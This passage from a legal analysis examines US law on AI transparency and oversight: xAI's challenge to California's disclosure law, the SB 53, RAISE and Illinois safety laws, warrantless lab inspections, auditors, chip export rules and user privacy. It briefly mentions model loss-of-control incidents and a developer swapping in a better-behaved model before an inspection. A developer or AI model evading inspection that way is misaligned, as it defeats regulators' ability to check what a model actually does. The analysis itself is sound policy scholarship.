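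Other supporters stressed uses for the information. AI researchers and two policy organisations wrote that hidden training data can conceal illegal material or "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions. The publisher of *Mother Jones*, which has its own stake because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles, said that the law helps reporters. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally litigates for free speech, asked for a relaxed standard, arguing that accurate information about products serves the public's First Amendment interests.

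xAI has a better argument about two of the twelve topics. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's purpose, and why it cleaned or altered them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees no controversy in why developers clean data. That is true of duplicates and broken files. But a developer may also remove racist text, pornography or writing that it considers propaganda, and a duty to explain those choices starts to resemble the one in *X Corp.* The court could protect xAI from that question and still let California ask where the data came from.

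The larger dispute is about where such duties would end. In the drug-price case, xAI warned that if a state may correct any "information asymmetry", where the seller knows more than the buyer, it could demand to know how Rolex sets its prices or how many hours a junior banker works. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer much the same question at the hearing on 18 November. The court had partly answered it nine days earlier in *Sanchez*, when it refused to let California demand forecasts or information about other companies' conduct. It did not explain how many facts a state may demand about a company's own product.

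Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings until the Ninth Circuit rules, and the duty to publish remains in force.

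The Supreme Court may change the rules first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their revenue and explain their prices. The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do for only about a dozen petitions a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026). If they take the case and limit lenient review to misleading advertisements, AB 2013 would probably face strict scrutiny after all.

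### When publication takes property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and publication destroys it for good. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) explains when the government must pay for that. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property where state law protects them. Whether disclosure took that property depended largely on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute allowed the agency to disclose such data, so a company that submitted it anyway could not expect secrecy.

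Massachusetts lost a similar case over cigarettes. It required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and officials could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, blocked the law. According to the lead opinion, the companies had guarded their recipes for decades and Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. Monsanto had received something valuable for its data, but the tobacco companies gained only permission to keep selling a lawful product, which the lead opinion did not accept as a fair exchange.

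AB 2013 resembles both cases. Developers who collected their data before California passed the law in September 2024 had no warning, like the tobacco companies. Those who have collected data since then knew what they would have to publish, as Monsanto did after 1978. California would argue that developers accepted the terms by offering their models there. That argument has been weaker since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could make growers give up their rights.

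The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' property claim because they worked in a "highly regulated" industry and so could not count on secrecy. That reasoning does not apply well to an AI lab that gathered its data in 2022, when almost no laws dealt specifically with AI models.

But AB 2013 also requires much less disclosure than Massachusetts did. A ranked list of ingredients could greatly help a rival copy a cigarette. A rival would learn almost nothing from being told that Grok trained on public web pages. xAI said in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That could be true if the company had found an archive that nobody else was using, but it would have to show a judge such an example.

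Even a strong property claim might not block the law. The Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays, and in *Monsanto* the Court refused an injunction because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. xAI's request for an injunction therefore depends more on its speech claim.

A legislature can avoid most of the property problem by having companies send sensitive information to an agency that keeps it confidential, because rivals then learn nothing and the secrets keep their value. Confidentiality reduces the speech problem much less. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement that an investment manager report its holdings to the financial regulator, and stressed that the regulator was the only audience. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit found a duty to report on children's safety unconstitutional, even though the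 reports were confidential, because companies had to form and write down opinions.

### Three safety laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad victory for xAI would threaten three state laws on AI safety. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of the most compute-intensive models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also includes transparency duties and adds independent audits.

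The laws combine duties that courts would probably treat differently.

| Duty | Main audience | Speech objection | Property objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | A state agency | Weak | Weak if the agency keeps the report confidential |
| Publishing a safety framework | The public | Moderate | Weak if the developer may black out secrets |
| Publishing risk assessments | The public | Strongest | Weak if the developer may black out secrets |

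Incident reports are the legally safest disclosures to require. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. A report of what happened, when and to which model resembles the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Sanchez*. It is also the information that other laboratories and hospitals would need most urgently. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects the developer's secrets but keeps outsiders from checking whether the agency acted on the reports.

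A safety framework explains how a developer will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. For a company that already has such a policy, publishing it resembles posting existing terms of service, which the court in *X Corp.* said may be commercial speech. xAI published a framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. A developer that does not believe AI poses catastrophic risks would have a stronger objection, because the law would make it write a policy about them. California could reply that the law regulates how a company handles a hazardous product, and that publishing the framework only lets others check whether the company follows it.

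The requirement to publish risk assessments is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by whether it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have to predict this because they cannot measure it directly, and the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked also required predictions. People also disagree politically about how dangerous AI is, so a court could easily call the subject contested.

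California has two good answers. The climate law made companies predict how a global problem might affect their finances, while SB 53 concerns hazards from the developer's own product. The danger in *NetChoice* was that children would see harmful content, whereas much of SB 53 is about what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack without human help. These distinctions would probably persuade a court to uphold the duty to publish test results, but are less certain to persuade it to uphold a duty to publish the developer's conclusion from those results.

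The trade-secret claim against SB 53 is weaker than the one against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. Developers must explain in general terms why they did so and keep the full text for five years. A developer could abuse this by blacking out embarrassing results, but an official can later compare the two versions.

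A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish only the facts about which tests they ran, how they ran them and how the model scored. It could require them to send any overall judgement of the danger to an agency in confidence. The public would not see the developer's own opinion of how dangerous its model is, which may be what most readers want to know, but independent experts could use the scores to form their own opinions.

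## May officials inspect a laboratory or its models without a warrant?

An agency that receives a developer's safety report may want to check it against the model, the test records or the laboratory. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses, though less strongly than homes. Without the developer's consent, officials usually need a warrant or a formal demand that the developer can challenge before facing a penalty. Neither is hard to get for a well-defined inspection. Congress could allow inspections without either if courts treated the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, as a "closely regulated" industry like mining, but courts probably would not do so today.

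### A warehouse, a junkyard and a motel

The rules come from cases about administrative searches, which check compliance with regulations rather than look for evidence of a crime. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a fire inspector wanted to look inside a locked warehouse during a routine canvass of the city, without a warrant or any particular reason to suspect that building. A court convicted the owner for refusing to let him in and imposed a suspended $100 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a business owner may insist on a warrant before an official enters premises closed to the public.

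The Court also made such warrants fairly easy to get. A judge applies a "flexible standard of reasonableness" that takes account of the public's need for inspections. An agency that wants only documents can demand them by subpoena without asking a judge first. The demand must be relevant, specific and not too broad, and the business must be able to have a court review it before being penalized for refusing.

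Twenty years later the Court allowed a search with no warrant at all in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plain-clothes police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from the vehicles, found that some were stolen and arrested him. A New York statute let police inspect such yards without a warrant, and the Court upheld it because owners in closely regulated industries can expect little privacy. Even in those industries, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

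- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

New York met the second condition because stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, warned that if junkyards counted as closely regulated, "few businesses will escape such a finding".

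The Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted five to four to strike down the inspection rule because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The majority said the Court had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, which are not "intrinsically dangerous". Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, an analysis for SCOTUSblog, that the Court appeared to be restricting the earlier doctrine.

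*Patel* leaves officials with a lot of power. An officer can fill in a subpoena form on the spot, with no evidence of a violation, and a hearing to review it happens only if the hotel objects. An officer who suspects that someone will alter the register can guard it until the hearing. An officer who needs to surprise the hotel can get a warrant without telling it.

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

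Supporters of surprise inspections can point out that an industry does not need a long history of regulation to be inspected without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court called it absurd to exempt a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power just because its rules were recent. Frontier models also seem inherently more dangerous than hotels, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests.

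Illinois has begun to regulate developers in ways that partly resemble New York's junkyard law. Starting in January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars developers with revenue above $500 million from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. These developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

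The resemblance is limited, though. New York checked whether junkyard owners were fit to run the business and told them that police would inspect it. Illinois asks developers for names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the Act sets up no programme of official inspections. A developer in Illinois therefore has little reason to expect an inspection, and the exception depends on that expectation. Federal testing is still officially voluntary. Developers can also argue that most people use their models for ordinary writing and programming, just as most people use hotels to sleep.

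The danger argument is fairly strong for models that have shown they can break into networks, but regulation of them is too limited to support the exception. A licensing statute with scheduled inspections could change that, though Congress would still have to show why inspectors could not get warrants. It might argue that a developer could delete logs or substitute a better-behaved model before an announced visit. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotels falsifying registers, and the Court rejected it because officers could guard the records or get a warrant without notifying the hotel. A judge could likewise order a developer to preserve its logs until a hearing.

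State constitutions may set stricter limits. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow *Burger* when interpreting the state constitution. New York officials therefore could not safely rely on the exception even if federal judges extended it to AI.

### From a request for records to a desk in the laboratory

The government can demand records more easily than anything else. An agency could ask for the results of every hacking test that a developer ran on one model in the past year, and the developer would struggle to argue that the request was vague or excessive. A demand for every message about safety since the company's founding would probably be too broad.

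The federal government briefly required reports of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act to direct the Commerce Department to make developers report on training runs above a set amount of computing power (10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models), on how they protected the weights, and on the results of safety tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. A Fourth Amendment challenge would probably have failed if developers could contest a demand before paying a penalty, because the order required specific reports, not laboratory inspections.

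The Defense Production Act also mentions inspections of premises, but an inspection that a statute permits can still be unconstitutional. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Congress had violated the Fourth Amendment by authorising workplace-safety inspectors to enter businesses without a warrant.

Testing a model through its API raises few Fourth Amendment problems once the model is on sale. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective browsed in an adult bookshop and bought two magazines. The Court held that he had not searched the shop, because it offered its goods to the public. An official who opens an account and asks a public model to attack a dummy network is in much the same position.

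An unreleased model is private, so compelled access to it looks more like a search. But in *See* the Court said it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business markets a product. Courts judge those programmes case by case for reasonableness. That passage could support Gottheimer's bill, which requires review before release. The government's case would be stronger if it tested the model through an API, because the developer would keep the weights on its own servers.

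Direct access to weights and internal logs is harder to justify. A thief could take the weights if an agency stores its copy insecurely, and the logs may contain years of confidential work. Without the company's consent, the government should expect to need a warrant or a subpoena that names the model, the files and the purpose. A judge would also have good reason to ask whether inspectors could examine the weights on the company's own machines instead of taking a copy.

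An evaluator who works permanently inside a company can see more than any other. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Because the companies are inviting these evaluators in, their presence raises no Fourth Amendment problem.

A law that forced a company to accept a government evaluator would raise a different problem, because a warrant normally covers a defined search, not an indefinite stay. The closest precedent is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But those plants operate under detailed federal licences, and their owners know about the inspectors when they apply. Congress would probably have to create a comparable licensing system before it could place officials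 in AI laboratories permanently.

### When consent is real

Officials need no warrant if the developer freely agrees to an inspection, but consent obtained through a false claim of authority does not count. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), police told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The Court held that she had not consented, because the police had implied that she could not refuse. A laboratory's consent would be invalid for the same reason if an official wrongly told it that the law required it to open its logs.

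Threats are harder to judge. Michael's warning about export controls would help a developer argue that it agreed to testing under pressure, but the government could answer that a large company with its own lawyers knows how to refuse.

Consent also has limits. A developer that lets officials test a model for hacking ability has not agreed to let them read its employees' messages. The developer can also usually withdraw its consent, though a contract may make that costly. Both sides would benefit from a written agreement on what the officials may examine, how long they may stay and whom they may tell.

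A licence can be a weaker kind of consent. In *Burger*, the Court repeated its earlier reasoning that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect his records and stock. But a company that cannot operate without a licence has not chosen freely, so the inspections must still be reasonable.

### When an auditor acts for the state

From January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, Illinois requires each large developer to hire a private, independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the Act the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement, though a draft federal bill also includes audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York do not require them.

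The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer pays the auditor, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the payment may not depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict an auditor whom a company hires for its own purposes, but if the state requires the audit, the auditor may count as the state's agent. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railway companies to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted but did not require other tests. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both, because the government had compelled the accident tests,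 and had encouraged the optional ones and wanted to share their results. The Court upheld all the tests as reasonable.

Illinois likewise compels the audit, prescribes what the report must contain and receives a copy. But the developer chooses the auditor, may require the auditor to read sensitive files only on the developer's premises, and may redact secrets before sending the report to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. A court could reasonably decide either way.

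The audits would probably be constitutional even if the Fourth Amendment applied. The Illinois General Assembly set a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, but the attorney general must sue to collect it. A developer could therefore put its objections to a judge before paying anything, whereas the police could arrest a Los Angeles hotel operator on the spot. The developer would still risk the penalty if the judge disagreed. The state's position would be much worse if an official asked an auditor to copy an executive's emails while she was in the building, because she would then be searching on the state's behalf and outside the purpose of the audit.

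CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that a California bill on registering AI auditors became law on 9 September. A 2025 draft from the California Legislature applied only to audits required by another state law, so a registry of that kind would not by itself give anyone access to a laboratory. The philanthropic group Omidyar Network (2026) supported the bill together with a companion, SB 813. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee has also analysed a proposal for a commission, including the attorney general or a delegate, that would develop standards for AI auditors. Such standards could make audits more reliable, but an auditor looks more like an agent of the state as the state directs its work more closely.

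An auditor's duty of confidentiality also affects what officials can learn about a developer without a warrant. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a 2025 version of AB 1405 under which an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information in response to an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. An inquiry is easier to make than a subpoena. Such a rule could let officials get information from the auditor that the developer might have refused to provide, and the developer might never have a chance to object. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a subpoena and notice to the developer.

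### What inspectors may see by accident

At Burger's junkyard, the police also found a wheelchair and a walking frame that had been in a stolen vehicle. The Supreme Court held that an inspection is not unconstitutional just because it may uncover other crimes, but it did not decide whether seizing those two items exceeded the inspection's scope.

What an inspector finds by accident in an AI laboratory is more likely to be users' conversations. An inspector checking whether a model's filters blocked hacking requests may have to read what users typed, including medical questions or drafts of a lawsuit. Users' right to object depends on other precedents, and the company's consent does not necessarily settle whether they have that right.

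Employees have somewhat less protection for messages on company systems. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit accepted that an employee could expect privacy in his locked office, but held that his employer could consent to a search of the computer there. A laboratory could therefore probably let inspectors read its internal messages, including an engineer's private complaint about her manager. Embedded evaluators would often see such messages because they work at the laboratory.

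Illinois restricts who can see some of this information. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. Only officials who need to know may read reports on the risks of models that a developer uses internally. But the state may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' secrets without legal authority.

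These rules protect developers better than users. Illinois lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but users' privacy is not on the list. A consent agreement or a warrant could require the company to remove names and personal details before inspectors read any conversations. If the inspectors suspected the company of hiding misuse, an independent person could compare a sample of the redacted conversations with the originals.

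## Does monitoring models mean monitoring the people who use them?

Monitoring models means monitoring their users to some extent. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to break into a network, but detecting that somebody is using it to do so requires records of what users type, who they are and how much computing power they rent. Companies hold nearly all of these records, so the legal disputes are mostly about when officials may see them and whether a law can make companies collect more.

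### What companies collect

Dangerous use shows up in prompts, and a company that runs a chatbot or an API receives every prompt and normally stores it, with the answer, for a while. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It can keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. A court can override terms like these. In 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted, and the order lasted more than four months.

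Investigators already seek these records. Best Lawyers describes the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in autumn 2025, which sought a user's ChatGPT history in a dark-web investigation. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that the FBI has used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

If only approved people may use a model with strong hacking skills, the provider has to check who they are, which creates an identity record. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to have someone show a government identity document before they can use its most advanced models through the API. Such a record can link a person's real name to their payment details, internet addresses and everything they later type. How long it is kept depends largely on the policies of the provider and any outside firm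 that checks the documents.

A developer without its own data centre must rent thousands of chips for weeks to do a large training run. The cloud provider can tell who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long without reading the customer's data. In 2023, Egan and Heim therefore proposed a know-your-customer scheme for providers of computing power, so that a government could learn of a frontier training run before the model existed.

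### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 15 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and that chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

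The rule targets companies tied to listed countries, not individual users in general. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country on the American arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5. That group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

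Roughly, BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, which nobody reaches by chatting with a model. Computing power in linked data centres counts together, so a Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at one site and 400 at a linked site exceeds the threshold.

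WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still calls the threshold low, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. As chips get faster, the threshold will also apply to customers with fewer of them, unless BIS raises it.

The ownership checks cover more customers than the licence requirement does. The supplier must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed places directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country if the customer trains models for a covered company or supplies models to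 one. A data centre in Jakarta may therefore have to ask an Indonesian tenant who owns it and whom it works for, even if the tenant has no connection with China.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered customers more broadly, including businesses owned or controlled by individuals in the listed countries. The other law firms tie the licence requirement to where a customer is headquartered, and mention control by individuals only in connection with the checks. BIS should clarify which customers the requirement covers, because a cautious data centre will otherwise turn away small companies with a Chinese investor.

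These records are mostly about businesses, though they will name some owners. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep them. Export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request.

A data centre that provided this much computing power to covered companies before publication has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

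The rule has the same legal weakness as the order that cut off access to Fable 5, because it contradicts BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The government's position is stronger here because the chips cross a border and BIS can attach conditions to their use, but it is weaker against a foreign operator that received its chips lawfully years ago and has only taken on a new customer.

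### The earlier plan for cloud customers, and tracking chips

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule for cloud companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including individuals, however little computing power the customer rented. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and keep them for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. They would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

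That plan would have affected ordinary people far more than the 2026 rule does. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to answer too. Comments closed in April 2024, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an order he signed in January 2021, so a future administration could revive them more easily.

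Narrower versions have survived as conditions of sale. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China requires recipients to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Other proposals would track the chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location and make exporters tell BIS if a chip turned up in the wrong place. One way to verify location is for a trusted server to send the chip a request and time the response, which only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

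Checking a chip's location reveals very little about users. A chip in a data centre has the same location whoever is renting it, though a chip in somebody's home computer would reveal more. For the same reason, location checks cannot replace customer checks. They could catch a smuggler who moved chips from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company that rented the chips in Malaysia. Nvidia has objected that built-in controls could give hackers a way in. That objection is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a chip that only answers a timing signal.

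### When a company holds the records

The Fourth Amendment gives people less protection for information they have given to someone else. This third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same about the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. If the doctrine applied in full to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not stop officials from demanding anyone's conversations without a warrant.

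In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone-location records. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained a suspect's records from his wireless carrier without a warrant, and the Court held that acquiring seven days of them was a search. Location records reveal far more than dialled numbers do, and a person who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

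On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it around that time. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search, even though officers had obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that he had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that nearly everything on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

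The reasoning in *Chatrie* helps chatbot users, although the case was about Google's Location History. The Supreme Court compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even though they sit on Google's servers. A prompt about an illness or a failing marriage is much more like a document than a dialled number. Officials can reply that a chatbot's user deliberately sends text to a company for processing, but that distinction is weak because Google's systems process emails too.

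The law firm Perkins Coie calls Fourth Amendment protection for chat histories an open question, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* suggests that it may depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine. Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That reasoning is harder to defend after *Chatrie*, but Pfefferkorn notes that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result in *Chatrie*, would protect stored data as the user's property, according to National Law Review.

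The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may protect users where the Constitution is unclear. It limits when companies may hand over customers' communications. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers are "contents" under the Act, so the government needs a warrant for them. Courts have treated search queries and text typed into web forms the same way for years. She reads the Maine warrant, which cited the Act, as a sign that the government agrees, though she admits that the agent may just have copied his usual template.

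The Act gives much less protection to records that identify a customer. Officials need only a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment method and internet addresses. A know-your-customer rule therefore makes companies create the kind of record that the law protects least, and once officials have a name, they know whose prompts to seek a warrant for.

The Act also limits what a company may disclose voluntarily. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity to the government. If the Act covers AI companies, Anthropic can describe an attack, but it generally can't hand over the attacker's chats without legal process unless an exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

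Police can also use a warrant to identify a person from a prompt. They could ask OpenAI to identify everyone who asked how to pick a particular lock in the week of a burglary. The Maine warrant sought a single account, but Pfefferkorn reasons that a company able to find one account by its prompt could probably find many. As a warning, she points to geofence warrants, which grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States before Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, so it has not ruled on whether police may search everyone's records to find one suspect.

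### Reporting customers without suspicion

A warrant concerns a suspect, but some laws require companies to report customers whom nobody suspects. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks had to identify their customers, keep copies of cheques and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Banks, a customers' group and the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

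The Supreme Court upheld the rules six to three. It held that record-keeping alone took nothing from customers, since officials still needed legal process to see the records. It also upheld the reports on large cash transactions, noting that banks were parties to those transactions. It did not decide the customers' objection to the reports, because no customer had claimed to have made such a transaction.

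A duty to report any customer who rents more than a set number of chips would closely resemble the duty in *Shultz*. It would cover large commercial transactions, depend on a numerical threshold and reveal nothing about what the customer thinks. A duty to report every user who asks about viruses would be very different, because it would reveal the contents of conversations and affect students, nurses and novelists. Justice Powell, in a concurrence joined by Justice Blackmun, warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise substantial constitutional questions, since a person's transactions can reveal his beliefs and associations. That concern applies more strongly to chats, which reveal both far more directly.

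*Shultz* also shows how a fixed reporting threshold comes to cover more transactions over time. The threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century while inflation reduced the real value of that sum.

### Anonymous users and foreign ones

Identity checks can also burden free speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political writing, and ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Someone who drafts a leaflet with a chatbot has a similar interest in keeping her name out of the provider's files. The law in *Lamont* had a similar flaw, since it made people identify themselves to the post office before they could read communist propaganda.

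But the Court allows some identity checks. In *Paxton* it accepted that adults may have to prove their age to visit pornographic websites. A rule requiring identification from people who want a model with unusual hacking skills would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because everyone could still write anonymously with other models. Requiring it from every chatbot user would be much harder to defend, since most users pose no danger.

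Nationality is harder to check than identity. An internet address suggests where someone is but not what passport she holds, so a provider could mistake an American in Paris for a foreigner and miss a Russian in Chicago. To exclude foreigners reliably, a provider has to ask citizens for proof too, which is why Anthropic shut out everyone when the June 2026 directive barred foreign persons. The November rule avoids most of this problem because it depends on where companies and their owners are based.

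Foreigners who live in the United States have constitutional rights, but courts defer heavily to the federal government when it treats them differently from citizens. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress deny a form of health insurance to many non-citizens. States have much less freedom, and state laws that disadvantage lawful permanent residents usually face strict scrutiny under *Graham v. Richardson* (1971). A state that barred foreign residents from using a powerful model would therefore probably lose in court, while a federal ban would have a better chance if Congress had authorised it.

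### Do people hold back when someone may be watching?

EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would be afraid to use AI systems for learning and seeking help. Research on older technology gives this prediction some support. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations about National Security Agency surveillance. Traffic had been rising, but it dropped suddenly after the revelations and then kept falling. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches before and after the revelations and found that people searched less afterward for terms that might get them into trouble with the government.

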